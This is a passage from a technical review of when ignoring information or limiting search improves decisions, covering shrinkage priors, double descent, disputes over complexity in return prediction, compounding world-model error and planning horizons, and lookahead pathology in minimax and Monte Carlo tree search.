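Parpart and colleagues prove that an infinitely large penalty produces equal weighting, provided the forecaster already knows which way each cue points. A growing penalty pushes all the weights towards zero, but only their relative sizes matter when comparing two cities, and these become equal as the prior outweighs the data. Take-the-best comes from a different prior, which suppresses information about how the cues overlap. When that prior is infinitely strong, each cue's weight depends only on its own validity, and a rule that decides by the strongest available signal gives the same answers as take-the-best.

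They then varied the strength of the priors on the 20 datasets from the 1999 contest. Priors of intermediate strength predicted best in every dataset. When the researchers gave the models the direction of each cue, even regression with almost no prior beat equal weighting. Much of equal weighting's advantage in the original contest therefore seems to come from regression getting the direction of some cues wrong in small samples. In their reanalysis of the house-price data, where the methods had to learn from the sample, take-the-best beat regression with 20 training cases and lost to it with 100.

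### When nobody knows the right prior

Brighton replies to this argument, and to Parpart and colleagues by name, that a prior can be right only relative to the probabilities in the environment. Nobody knows those probabilities for burglars, bank failures or share prices. A forecaster can assume some probabilities and calculate the best response to them, but that response is best for the assumed problem, which may differ from the real one. The alternative is to test several methods on cases not used to fit them and prefer the one with the lowest error, without claiming that it is optimal.

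The reply weakens the claim that ignoring information is never best. Parpart and colleagues found the best prior strengths from accuracy on the test cases, which a forecaster cannot know in advance. A prior can also be badly wrong. If the true weight in the one-cue example were 1 instead of 0.2, a penalty of 25 with 25 cases would give an error of 0.26, while the ordinary estimate's error would still be 0.04.

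But the reply gives no reason to prefer simple rules to moderate priors. A forecaster can choose the ridge penalty by testing different values on held-out cases, so ridge regression is one of the methods she would try under Brighton's own approach. The penalty does not have to be exactly right. In the one-cue example with 25 cases, multiplying the ordinary estimate by any fraction between 0 and 1 gives a lower error than either ignoring the cue or using the full estimate. With ten cases, any fraction up to 0.57 does.

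The case for ignoring a cue is much stronger when the world may change after the forecaster has collected her data. Suppose she estimates the cue's weight from 25 cases and uses half the estimate, and the true weight then falls from 0.2 to 0.05. Her error is 0.0125, five times the 0.0025 she would have had by ignoring the cue. She would have done better than ignoring it only by using less than a quarter of the estimate. If the cue's direction reverses, using any fraction of the estimate is worse on average than ignoring the cue. She could not have foreseen either change by testing on held-out cases from the old period.

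In *Is sophistication a panacea?*, Laguerre (2026) extends this result to regressions with many features, comparing them with a forecast of zero. The regression can beat zero if the forecaster shrinks its weights enough, except when the useful signal is spread evenly across the directions in which the data vary. More shrinkage is needed when the signal is weaker relative to the noise. If the relationship changes between fitting and use, the regression needs a stronger signal to beat zero. Laguerre suggests estimating the signal's usual strength, then setting the shrinkage penalty high enough to allow for a weaker signal. This requires less knowledge than a full prior, but the forecaster still needs some idea of how much the signal could weaken.

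Deep uncertainty is therefore a reason to shrink estimates more than past data suggest, and to ignore a cue altogether if its direction might reverse. Some simple rules, such as equal weighting, would still do worse after a reversal because they depend on the direction of each cue. The 1/N rule avoids this problem because it uses no past returns.

### Models with more parameters than data

Many very large models predict well even though they fit their training data perfectly, whereas the U-shaped curve suggests that a model with more parameters than data points should predict poorly. As a model gains parameters, its prediction error often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model can just fit every case, and then falls again. This pattern is called *double descent*.

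Linear regression shows how it happens. With 100 cases and 100 features, exactly one set of weights fits every case, noise included, and it often has to combine huge positive weights with huge negative ones. With more features than cases, infinitely many sets of weights fit perfectly. The usual method, called *ridgeless regression*, takes the set with the smallest sum of squares. Extra features let it fit the noise with smaller weights, which do less damage on new cases. If the features are independent and normally distributed and the noise has a variance of 1, the error that noise in the training data adds to predictions is as follows:

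| Number of features (100 cases) | Error added by noise in the training data |
|---|---|
| 50 | 1.0 |
| 90 | 10.0 |
| 110 | 11.1 |
| 200 | 1.0 |
| 1,000 | 0.1 |

A model needs more than falling variance to be useful. With 1,000 such features and 100 cases, ridgeless regression recovers on average only a tenth of each true weight, so it misses most of the signal. Very large models do better when the signal is concentrated in the directions where the data vary most and when there is little noise. Laguerre notes that models of share returns rarely explain more than 5% of the variation.

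The decomposition of error into bias, variance and noise holds for any method, so double descent does not contradict it. Double descent does show that the number of parameters can be a poor measure of how sensitive a model is to its sample. The two versions of take-the-best already suggested this, since they have the same number of parameters but different variances. The U-shaped curve is still a good guide when a forecaster adds parameters to a model that has far fewer parameters than data points. Varying the penalty in a very large model also involves a trade-off, since too little shrinkage leaves the model sensitive to noise and too much removes the signal.

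### The dispute over the "virtue of complexity"

*The Virtue of Complexity in Return Prediction* (Malamud, Kelly and Zhou, 2024) proves, under its assumptions, that simple models severely understate how predictable stock returns are, compared with models that have more parameters than observations. It reports the same pattern in American share prices. Its most striking model turned 15 predictors, such as the ratio of dividends to prices, into 12,000 features by taking sines and cosines of random combinations of them. Each month, the model was fitted to only the previous 12 months of data and used to predict the next month's return on the whole market. An investor who followed its forecasts would have done well over the historical record.

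*Seemingly Virtuous Complexity in Return Prediction* (Nagel, 2025) gives a simpler explanation. When the model has far more features than months of data, its forecast is a weighted average of the last 12 returns, with more weight on months whose predictors were similar to today's. The predictors change slowly, so the most recent months are nearly always the most similar. The model therefore predicts that recent gains will continue, which makes it a momentum strategy. When the predictors are volatile, past months are less similar to today and the strategy takes smaller positions.

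Nagel built a strategy that does this directly. It gives the latest month a weight of 12/78, the month before it 11/78, and so on down to 1/78, then divides the total by the recent variance of the predictors. The ratio of its return beyond what the market explained to its risk was 0.39, compared with 0.26 for the large model. After Nagel controlled for this simple strategy, the large model's extra return fell by about two-thirds and was no longer statistically significant.

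Two further experiments tested whether the large model had learned anything about returns. In the first, Nagel altered past returns so that losses tended to follow gains. The model still followed a momentum strategy and did worse than its market exposure would explain. In the second, he removed most of the predictive content of the 15 predictors but kept their slow movement and changing volatility. The model performed almost as well as before. Both results fit the view that the model succeeded because its momentum strategy happened to suit the period, and nearly all of its gains came before the 1970s.

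Malamud and Kelly (2025), in *Understanding The Virtue of Complexity*, reply that such challenges have little bearing on their theory or their empirical findings. They distinguish a model's "nominal" complexity from its "effective" complexity and stress that a small sample limits what any model can learn. On the 12-month model, Nagel's argument is stronger, because the model's behaviour hardly changed when his experiments changed what there was to learn. His experiments do not show that large models are useless in finance. Nagel points out that, given decades of data, the same method could look for earlier periods that resembled the present and average what happened next.

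Ignoring information can help even within very large models. *The Virtue of Sparsity in Complexity* (2026) compared portfolios that spread small weights over all their features with portfolios that set most weights to zero. The sparse portfolios had lower returns relative to risk at lower levels of complexity, but higher ones once the number of features grew large enough. Laguerre finds that if the world changes and the signal is weaker in use than it was in the training data, the damage grows with the number of random features.

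Some of the disagreement about simplicity has softened. Gigerenzer co-wrote *Is Ockham's Razor Losing Its Edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025), a review that concludes that more complex models are sometimes essential and that simple and complex models can complement each other.

### From estimation to search

High variance in a fitted model is a reason to search less only if searching harder makes the agent's choice more sensitive to errors in its estimates. Bias and variance are properties of the estimates themselves, and an agent that has estimated the costs of three dams does not make those estimates any worse by checking which is lowest.

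The comparison between ordinary and greedy take-the-best comes close to testing whether extra computation raises variance. Brighton and Gigerenzer suggest that greedy ordering may "oversearch", but they leave the link between oversearching and variance to future research. In their results, the greedy version's extra computation raised variance in the environment where every cue was reliable and lowered it in the one structured like binary numbers.

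Squared error also doesn't measure how much an agent loses by choosing badly. If an agent overestimates the cost of every dam by $5 million, its squared error is large but it still picks the right dam. A much smaller error can make it pick the more expensive of two dams, but this wastes little money if their true costs are close. Errors do the most harm when they make a much worse option look best.

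The planners in Mombasa could check how much this problem affects their own search by refitting the river model many times, each time leaving out a few of the 14 years of readings, and running both a short and a long search on each version. If the long search's choice of dam changes more often between versions than the short search's, the long search is passing more of the estimation error into the decision, and its other benefits have to make up for that. If its choice is just as stable, variance is no reason to stop early. The check would not reveal an error that affects all 14 years, such as a gauge that always reads too low.

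## How far ahead to plan with an inaccurate world model

A planner that looks several steps ahead uses each of its world model's predictions as the starting point for the next, so an error in the first prediction can affect every later one. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the field that builds agents that learn from rewards, call this *compounding error*. It is a major reason a longer plan can turn out worse than a shorter one.

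### How errors grow over simulated steps

Suppose a world model adds a new error of at most ε at each step, and the system multiplies any error already present by L. After H steps the total error is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + L^(H−1)) = ε(L^H − 1)/(L − 1)

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the same rate of growth. With ε = 0.01 and L = 1.2, the error can reach 0.26 after ten steps and 1.87 after twenty. With L = 0.5, it never exceeds 0.02, no matter how long the simulation runs.

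Errors in predicting a reservoir's level can grow or disappear. If a river model overestimates inflow by a million cubic metres a month, the predicted amount of stored water drifts further from the real amount every month. But once a wet season fills the reservoir, the predicted and real levels are both at capacity, and the accumulated error disappears.

In *Investigating Compounding Prediction Errors in Learned Dynamics Models*, Lambert, Pister and Calandra (2022) trained neural networks to predict simulated systems whose stability they could adjust. In stable systems, where disturbances die away, the prediction error soon levelled off. It grew quickly as the systems approached instability, and in unstable systems it grew too fast to plot. The system's behaviour affected long-term error more than the type of model did.

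When outcomes are random, a model's errors are in the probabilities it assigns to next states. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model puts on the wrong next states for any state and action. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, prove that after t steps the model's distribution over states still overlaps with the true one by at least (1 − δ)^t. With δ = 0.01, the overlap is at least about 90% after ten steps and 37% after a hundred.

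They also calculate how wrong the predicted value of a course of action can be. If each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, the model has the rewards right and the effective horizon is h, the error is at most

h − h/(1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.01, this bound is 0.83 out of a possible 10 for a horizon of 10, and about 50 out of a possible 100 for a horizon of 100. An older bound, which adds another δ at every step, gives 99 for a horizon of 100, so it is almost uninformative for long horizons.

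One remedy is to avoid chaining predictions. In *Combating the Compounding-Error Problem with a Multi-step Model*, Asadi, Kim and colleagues (2019) trained a model to predict the result of a whole sequence of actions at once. This model led to better choices than a one-step model did.

### The planning-horizon bound

An error in predicted value does no harm if it affects every plan equally. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) therefore examines how much an agent loses by acting on the plan that looks best in a learned world model.

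The task has a discount factor, γ_eval, which determines how much weight later rewards actually get. The planner uses its own discount factor, γ, which can be smaller. A *policy* is a rule that names an action for every state. The *planning loss* is the true value of the best policy minus the true value of the policy the planner picks, both calculated using γ_eval.

Suppose the agent knows the rewards and has seen n outcomes of each action in each state. Let h_eval = 1/(1−γ_eval) and h = 1/(1−γ) be the two effective horizons. With probability at least 1 − p, the planning loss is at most

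R(h_eval − h) + 2R·h²·√( ln(2·S·A·|Π_γ| / p) / (2n) )

Here R is the largest possible reward, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π_γ| is the number of policies that would be best under at least one conceivable world model.

The first term is the loss from neglecting later reward. If the task has an effective horizon of 100 and the planner uses 10, the planner could miss up to 90 times the largest reward. This loss is zero when the horizons match.

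The second term is the loss caused by errors in the learned model. It grows with the square of the planner's horizon and shrinks with the square root of the number of samples. It also grows with the number of policies that could look best under some model. With γ = 0, the planner takes the highest immediate reward, so (barring ties) only one policy can look best, and errors in predicting later states don't affect its choice. With a larger γ, a policy can look best because of rewards predicted far in the future, so different policies will look best under different models.

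Jiang and colleagues prove that this set of policies never shrinks as γ rises, and that for a large enough γ it usually contains at least A^(S−2) of the A^S possible policies. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024. A planner that picks among so many policies using a few observations can overfit, just as a very flexible curve can overfit a few days of temperatures.

The following table applies the bound to a task with ten states, two actions, a maximum reward of 1 and an effective horizon of 100. It uses p = 0.05 and counts all 1,024 policies.

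| Planner's effective horizon | Neglected reward | Model-error term, 10,000 samples | Total, 10,000 samples | Total, 1 million samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 0.1 | 99.1 | 99.0 |
| 10 | 90 | 5.2 | 95.2 | 90.5 |
| 20 | 80 | 20.9 | 100.9 | 82.1 |
| 50 | 50 | 130.5 | 180.5 | 63.0 |
| 100 | 0 | 521.8 | 521.8 | 52.2 |

These totals are poor predictions of the actual loss. No policy can lose more than 100 here, so a bound of 521.8 is uninformative. The totals are useful for showing how the best horizon lengthens with more data, from about 10 steps with 10,000 samples of each action in each state to nearly the full 100 steps with a million.

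### Experiments on the planning horizon

To test the prediction, Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten states and two actions. The planner learned a model from 5, 10, 20 or 50 records of ten random moves each, then computed the exact best policy for that model. As γ rose, the policy's value in the learned model kept improving, but its true value first improved and then declined.

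The best γ rose with the amount of data, but even with 50 records it averaged less than 0.65. That is an effective horizon of under three steps, while the task's horizon was 100. Short horizons suit these problems because each action sends the agent to one of five random states, so its earlier choices soon stop mattering. A robot crossing a maze would gain more from planning further ahead.

*Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Arumugam, Abel and colleagues, 2018) repeated the experiment with the same result. It also notes that the bound favours an intermediate horizon only for a fairly narrow range of sample sizes, while in the simulated problems an intermediate horizon works best much more reliably. Fifty records provide about 25 samples of each action in each state, and with so few, the bound would favour looking only at the immediate reward.

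In a further experiment, Jiang and colleagues varied planning compute directly. The planner had an accurate simulator, but the problem had too many states to examine fully, so it estimated values from a limited number of simulated runs. Whether it used 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 runs, an intermediate search depth earned the most reward, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. Extra computation therefore helped when it was used to simulate more runs, but looking further ahead with the same number of runs eventually made the choices worse.

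An agent can also use its data to choose a horizon. Jiang and colleagues divided the records into three parts, learned a model from two of them, planned with several values of γ, and scored each resulting policy in a model learned from the third part. They repeated this for each part and chose the γ with the best average score, which performed nearly as well as the best fixed γ at every sample size. The method is weaker when data are scarce, because a model built from a few records makes the world look too predictable and can overrate a short-sighted policy.

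### Planner overfitting and its remedies

Arumugam and colleagues use the term *planner overfitting* for behaviour that exploits errors in a learned model. They prove a general version of the bound. When a planner considers only some policies, its loss is at most the value it gives up by excluding the others plus twice the largest gap between a considered policy's value in the model and its value in reality. Adding policies never increases the first term or decreases the second.

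A short horizon is one way to limit the set of policies. Arumugam and colleagues tried two others. In the first, the planner assumed it would sometimes act at random, which makes it harder to tailor a plan to the model's errors. A moderate amount of assumed randomness worked best, and the best amount fell as the data increased.

In the second, they used a computer game in which the player lands a spacecraft. They trained a world model on 40,000 recorded episodes, then trained neural networks of different sizes to land the craft inside that model. Larger networks kept doing better in the model, but performance in the real game declined once the hidden layer had more than about 250 units.

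A shorter horizon is also closely related to the shrinkage that helps regression with small samples. Rathnam, Murphy and Doshi-Velez (2021) prove in *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* that planning with a lower discount factor gives the same best policy as keeping the true one and mixing the learned model with one in which every next state is equally likely. If the true discount factor is 0.99, planning with 0.6 is like assuming that every step has a 39% chance of leading to a random state.

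A lower discount factor shortens the planning horizon, but it has the limitation of shrinking every prediction by the same proportion, including predictions about actions the agent has tried thousands of times. Rathnam and colleagues tested shorter horizons on a task with a small reward nearby and a large one further away. A shorter horizon helped when the data came from random moves. As more of the data came from an expert, who headed for the right goal, neither a shorter horizon nor the other forms of shrinkage they tried improved the result.

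An agent with good prior knowledge can plan further ahead. In *POMRL* (2022), Khetarpal, Vernade and colleagues studied an agent that faces a series of similar tasks and uses the earlier ones to improve its model of the next. Their version of the bound is tighter when the agent has completed more tasks and when the tasks are more alike, so the agent can use a longer horizon. Planners in Mombasa have no earlier centuries of rapid warming to learn from, so they have reason to rely less on the later part of their simulations.

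### When a world model ranks plans wrongly

A world model can predict well on average and still rank two plans in the wrong order. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues, 2026) formally defines a world model as *exploitable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that π is better in reality but π′ is better according to the model.

They prove that such a pair nearly always exists when the agent can mix its actions in any proportions within some range, for example by turning left 30% of the time, or 31%. The only exceptions are when the model ranks all the policies correctly or when every policy is equally good, either in the model or in reality.

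The proof considers small changes to a policy. If a change raises the policy's value in the model but lowers it in reality, the model misranks the old and new policies. Otherwise, the model and reality agree about every small change throughout some range of policies. A policy's value is a ratio of two polynomials in its action probabilities, so if the two rankings match over a small range, they must match everywhere.

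The result still holds when the agent chooses only among nearly optimal policies, but restricting it to a short list of policies sometimes avoids the problem. For example, if one policy earns the maximum reward at every step, another earns nothing and a third always falls in between, the agent will rank them correctly with any possible model. But Bhamidipaty and colleagues found no general condition that guarantees this.

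The theorem is weaker than its title suggests, because it proves only that a misranked pair exists. The difference in value may be tiny, and the planner may never choose the worse of the two. In this report, model exploitation means that a model error leads the planner to prefer a worse plan.

### The safe horizon

To set aside trivial mistakes, Bhamidipaty and colleagues call a model *ε-exploitable* only if it misranks two policies by more than ε and the true difference between them is also more than ε. They then calculate a *safe horizon*, the longest effective horizon at which this cannot happen:

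H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

The formula follows from Lobel and Parr's bound on errors in value. Suppose the model's estimate of any policy's value is off by at most B. If π is really better than π′ by more than ε, but the model's estimate is higher for π′ by more than ε, then the errors on the two policies must add up to more than 2ε. They can add up to at most 2B, so this is impossible if B is no larger than ε. Setting B equal to ε and solving for the horizon gives H.

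With rewards between 0 and 1, ε = 1 is the most an agent can earn in one undiscounted step. The formula then simplifies to H = 1 + 1/√δ:

| Largest one-step error δ | Safe horizon for ε = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 steps |
| 0.01 | 11 steps |
| 0.0001 | 101 steps |

Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about tenfold.

The safe horizon is a worst-case guarantee, not necessarily the best horizon for planning. Bhamidipaty and colleagues can construct a world in which the model seriously misranks policies at longer horizons, but in most worlds a planner might look much further ahead without harm. The guarantee assumes that the planner and the task use the same discount factor. Suppose the safe horizon is 11 steps and the task's horizon is 100. A planner that looks 11 steps ahead won't seriously misrank policies by their 11-step value, but it may pick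 one that does badly over 100 steps. The first term of the bound by Jiang and colleagues accounts for this loss.

The formula also requires knowing δ, which depends on the model's worst prediction across all states and actions. If an agent has never tried some action, it may have no basis for assuming δ is below 1, and the safe horizon is then two steps. Under deep uncertainty, an analyst can use the formula to see how quickly the guarantee weakens as the assumed error grows, but not to find a trustworthy horizon.

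### Errors that matter to the decision

The safe horizon depends on all prediction errors, including errors about things that make no difference to the agent. Wang, Fan and Huang (2026), in *Not All Errors Matter*, tested how much the distinction between relevant and irrelevant errors matters. In their small grid world, an agent has to collect a key, open a door and reach a goal. Six numbers describe what the agent needs to know, such as its position and whether it has the key. Another six describe distractions, such as a colour and two wandering objects.

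They added random errors to an otherwise perfect world model and varied where the errors fell. Two of the resulting models had almost the same total error, 0.151 and 0.152. With the first, which was wrong only about the distractions, the agent reached the goal in 97% of attempts, as often as with a perfect model. It succeeded in only 37% with the second, which was mostly wrong about positions, the key and the door.

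Wang and colleagues use *decision-relevant prediction error* to mean a model's error on the features that affect the choice. Across 55 models, this error had a rank correlation of −0.84 with success, compared with −0.25 for total error. Which errors are relevant depends on the task. When the colour indicated which of two goals was safe, the success rate of a model that was often wrong about the colour fell from 97% to 82%.

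They also tested searches of one, two and four steps ahead. Errors about distractions did no harm at any depth, while errors about relevant features did more harm the deeper the planner searched. This result exaggerates the case for shallow search, because the planner had exact value estimates for the states at the end of each simulated sequence. With exact estimates, a planner gains nothing by looking beyond the next step, and each extra step adds more error from the world model.

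The new measure works less well for models that learn from data. One model learned from 12,000 random moves, which seldom included picking up the key. Its average errors were small, but it never learned that the agent carries the key after reaching it, and the agent using it never reached the goal. Neither measure reliably ranked seven learned models by success. The model with the lowest decision-relevant error, which had left out the distractions, succeeded only 4% of the time. An attempt to learn from data which features were relevant also failed, assigning about 40% of the weight to distractions.

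One-step accuracy can also be a poor guide to how well a model supports long plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compared three versions of a learned world model on a navigation task. The version with the most accurate one-step predictions was the worst for planning over a long horizon. The comparison can't establish why, because it included only three versions and they also differed in how much past information they used.

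### Choosing between the world model and the value estimate

A planner that stops after H simulated steps scores each sequence of actions by adding the rewards it predicts to its value estimate for the state it ends in:

score = r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(H−1)·r_(H−1) + γ^H·V̂(s_H)

With a short search, the score depends mostly on the value estimate V̂. A longer search gives V̂ less weight but relies more on the world model to predict the rewards along the way and the final state. For γ = 0.99, the weight on V̂ is 0.95 after five steps, 0.82 after twenty and 0.37 after a hundred.

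Planning depth should therefore depend on whether the world model or the value estimate is more accurate. Looking one step further is worthwhile if the world model predicts that step more reliably than the value estimate already accounts for it. A planner should stop early if its value estimate is good and its world model is rough, and continue if the reverse is true. However, errors in value estimates can also make deeper tree searches worse.

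Experiments that vary only the planning depth fit this rule. *Imitating, Fast and Slow* (2022) tested searches of 0, 10, 50 and 100 steps with a learned value estimate and learned rewards. Neither the shortest nor the longest search was best, which suggests that both the value estimate and the rewards contained errors. In *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024), planning five steps ahead worked much better than planning one step ahead, but planning nine steps ahead brought no lasting improvement. The planner's value estimate already accounted for the longer-term goal.

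*HaM-World* (2026) provides the clearest case of extra planning compute making choices worse. It varied only the number of steps the planner looked ahead, using trained world models for four control tasks. The best setting was between 6 and 14 steps in every task. At 20 steps, planning took 3.2 to 4.6 times as long as at the usual 6, and performance in three of the four tasks fell by between 8.8% and 85.8%. Errors built up within each simulated plan enough to change which action looked best, even though the planner observed the real state and replanned after every action, which kept errors from building up across real actions.

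The best planning depth can also vary within a task. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes an agent that learns how much error its model accumulates around each state and plans further ahead where the model is more accurate. It learned more efficiently than the methods it was compared with. However, the agent needs enough experience to learn where its model is inaccurate.

The rule helps less when both the world model and the value estimate are poor. The Mombasa planners might distrust their rainfall projections for the 2080s and simulate only to 2060. They would then need to estimate what each dam will be worth from 2060 onwards, which also depends on rainfall in the 2080s.

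## When deeper search in game trees leads to worse moves

A chess program has an exact model of what every move does. But it can rarely search to the end of the game, so it estimates the value of the positions where its search stops. Searching deeper usually makes up for some of the errors in these estimates, because it reaches positions closer to the end. Around 1980, however, researchers found games in which searching deeper leads a program to choose worse moves, an effect called *lookahead pathology*.

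### How minimax passes errors up the tree

*Minimax* is the standard search method for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. The players are usually called Max and Min. The program builds a tree of moves and replies down to some search depth and estimates the value for Max of each position at the bottom. It then works upwards, giving each position where Max is to move the highest value among the positions Max could move to, and each position where Min is to move the lowest value among the positions Min could move to. If the tree reaches the end of the game, minimax finds the best move.

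*Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search* (Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau, 2018) works through a small tree in which the value estimate labels each position a win or a loss for Max. The estimate is wrong 10% of the time, independently for each position. Max has two moves, and Min has two replies to each. The first move wins for Max whatever Min does, while the second loses because one of Min's replies wins for Min.

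Suppose the program searches as far as Min's replies:

- **After the good move**, both replies lead to wins for Max. The program assumes that Min will choose the lower value, so one wrong label is enough to make the good move look lost. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9², or 19%.
- **After the bad move**, the program sees a win for Max only if it mislabels Min's winning reply and labels the other one correctly. The chance is 0.1 × 0.9, or 9%.

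The program therefore misjudges the starting position as lost with probability 0.19 × 0.91, or about 17%. If it had applied the value estimate directly to the starting position, it would have been wrong only 10% of the time.

The deeper search also chooses the good move less often. If the program breaks ties at random, its chance of choosing the good move is the average of its chances of labelling each move correctly, (0.81 + 0.91)/2, or 86%. A program that looked only one move ahead would choose correctly 90% of the time. Even if both replies to the bad move had won for Min, the deeper search would only have matched that 90%.

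The error grows at positions where every option is bad for the player to move, because mislabeling just one of them as good makes a lost position look won. It shrinks wherever that player has a good option. Zuckerman and colleagues point out that any game both players have a chance of winning must contain such lost positions, so they expect deeper search to hurt in some parts of every interesting game.

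### Pearl's board-splitting game

Dana Nau and Don Beal independently discovered that deeper search can lead to worse moves. In *Pathology on Game Trees* (1980), Nau described an infinite class of game trees in which deeper search makes decisions "more and more random". That result relied on an assumed pattern of errors, so in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games* (1982), Nau looked for the same effect in a playable game with a natural way to estimate a position's value.

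The computer scientist Judea Pearl invented the game to study how efficiently programs search. It starts with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. The first player cuts the board in half vertically and throws one half away, the second player does the same horizontally, and they take turns until one square is left. If that square contains a 1, the player who moved last wins. The value estimate is the number of ones left on the board.

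Nau also built a second version of this game that kept the same moves and value estimate but filled the board differently. Each move in the game tree received a random value of +1 or −1, and a square contained a 1 if the values of the moves leading to it added up to more than zero. Two positions that share most of their earlier moves therefore tend to be similarly good or bad, whereas in Pearl's game the true values of two positions at the same depth are unrelated.

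The table shows how often minimax chose correctly twelve moves from the end, when one move won and the other lost. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Search depth | Pearl's game | Twin with similar neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 87% |
| 4 | 61% | 92% |
| 7 | 60% | 96% |
| 10 | 52% | 98% |
| 11 | 100% | 100% |

In Pearl's game, searching ten moves ahead was barely better than guessing. Searching eleven moves ahead was always right, because the number of ones determines the winner when only one move remains.

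The value estimate became much more accurate towards the end of Pearl's game. A player who looked one move ahead chose correctly 63% of the time with twelve moves left, 81% with six left and 95% with three left. Deeper searches used these better estimates and still chose worse moves. Nau (1983) reports Pearl's calculation that the estimate's error would have to fall by more than half with each extra level to prevent this. The small tree suggests why, since one level of minimax turned an error of 10% into 19% at a position with two bad options.

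### Why chess mostly escapes

In chess and other popular games, programs that search deeper have almost always played better. Nau noted in 1982 that the most successful chess programs searched as deeply as they could, even if this meant using a faster, less accurate value estimate. Faster hardware was later a key reason for the success of IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, because it allowed deeper minimax searches.

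Nau's explanation was that neighbouring chess positions resemble one another, as positions do in the twin game. A player who is a queen ahead will usually still be ahead a few moves later. Pearl doubted that chess positions are similar enough. According to Sadikov, Bratko and Kononenko, he pointed out that one bad move can spoil almost any strong position.

Pearl suggested that early endings, such as a quick checkmate, keep chess programs from playing worse when they search deeper, because they make the values of some positions close to the current one certain. Abramson (2013) tested this in *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* by running a game-playing program with two ways of estimating a position's value. Deeper search made the program play worse when it could recognize wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognize them at various levels.

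In *Pathology in heuristic search*, Luštrek (2008) explains how deeper search can help even without similar neighbours or early endings. Beal's model had only wins and losses, and the program confused them equally often at every depth. Luštrek instead gave positions values on a continuous scale and added random error of a constant size. Each move changes a position's value a little, and these changes add up, so a balanced game leads to many positions that are clearly won or lost. The error rarely makes a clear win look like a loss, so the program confuses wins and losses less often as it searches deeper. In Luštrek's model, this improvement outweighed the errors that minimax amplifies.

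The protection disappears if the value estimate is too coarse. Minimax removes high and low values as it works up the tree, so an estimate with only a few possible values soon has just two left, as in Beal's model. This happens faster when each position has more moves, because minimax keeps only one of their values.

*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined these influences together in artificial and real games. Lookahead pathology was most likely when positions had many moves, nearby positions were not very similar, and the value estimate was coarse. The real games were two chess endgames, a modified version of the African game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a one-player sliding-tile puzzle. According to Zuckerman and colleagues, deeper search led to worse decisions in 5.5–9.2% of the chess endgame positions and 19.7% of the puzzle positions, although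 it still helped in the chess endgames overall. In kalah, pathology occurred throughout the game when players had enough possible moves.

Deeper search can also lead to better moves while its estimates become less accurate. Sadikov and colleagues found this in the chess endgame of king and rook against king. The errors were similar for all the positions where the search stopped, so they did not change which move looked best.

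A program can also search less only at positions where searching increases error. Zuckerman and colleagues modified minimax to estimate the probability of error at each position with and without further search, and to keep the more reliable answer. In the small tree, the modified program uses the direct estimate for the good move, which has a 10% error, so its error at the starting position is 0.10 × 0.91, or 9.1%, instead of 17%. In Pearl's game, with a value estimate that was wrong 20% of the time, the program made over 20% more correct decisions than minimax at a search depth of seven. It also beat minimax at every depth tested in a modified version of kalah.

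Ordinary minimax can skip branches that cannot affect its choice, but the modified version has to visit them to calculate their errors. It also requires a figure for how often the value estimate is wrong, and a suitable one for kalah was found by trial and error. Its calculations assume that errors are independent, but a value estimate that is wrong about one position will often be wrong about the positions that follow from it.

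### How Monte Carlo tree search works

*Monte Carlo tree search*, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo, concentrates on promising moves instead of searching every move to the same depth. The program repeats three steps:

1. **Select.** Starting from the current position, it moves down the tree, each time choosing the move with the highest score.
2. **Evaluate.** When it reaches a new position, it adds the position to the tree and estimates its value. It may do this by playing random moves to the end of the game or by using a neural network.
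3. **Update.** It includes the new value in the average result of every position it passed through.

In the most widely used version, called UCT, the score of a move is

average result so far + c · √(ln n / m)

where n is the number of times the program has visited the current position and m is the number of times it has tried this move. The second part rewards moves that the program has tried less often, and the constant c sets the size of the reward.

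Suppose the program has visited a position 100 times. It has tried one move 80 times with an average result of 0.6 and a second move 20 times with an average of 0.5. With c = 1, the scores are 0.84 and 0.98, so it tries the second move next. With c = 0.1, the scores are 0.62 and 0.55, so it tries the first move again. When its budget runs out, it plays the move with the highest average.

A 2006 proof shows that UCT finds the best move if it can search forever, but it doesn't show whether 10,000 rounds of search give a better move than 100.

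### Critical win-loss games

Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, invented a family of games to study when deeper search leads to worse moves. They build each game from the top down and label every position as won by one player or the other. If the player to move is losing, every move leaves that player losing. If the player is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others loses it with a fixed probability called the *critical rate*. This rate ranges from 0, where no move is ever a mistake, to 1, where a winning player always has exactly one correct move.

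A rate of 1 causes trouble for a method that averages. Suppose Max is winning and every position has two moves. The game's construction determines how many of the later positions are wins for Max:

| Moves after the current position | Won by Max after the correct move | Won by Max after the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 50% |
| 4 | 75% | 62.5% |
| 6 | 68.8% | 65.6% |
| 8 | 67.2% | 66.4% |

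The gap between the averages for the two moves halves with every extra move of depth. If UCT explores the tree evenly, most of the positions it visits are at the deepest levels, so the averages become almost equal even if the program labels every position correctly. Minimax with the same perfect labels would find the correct move by looking one move ahead.

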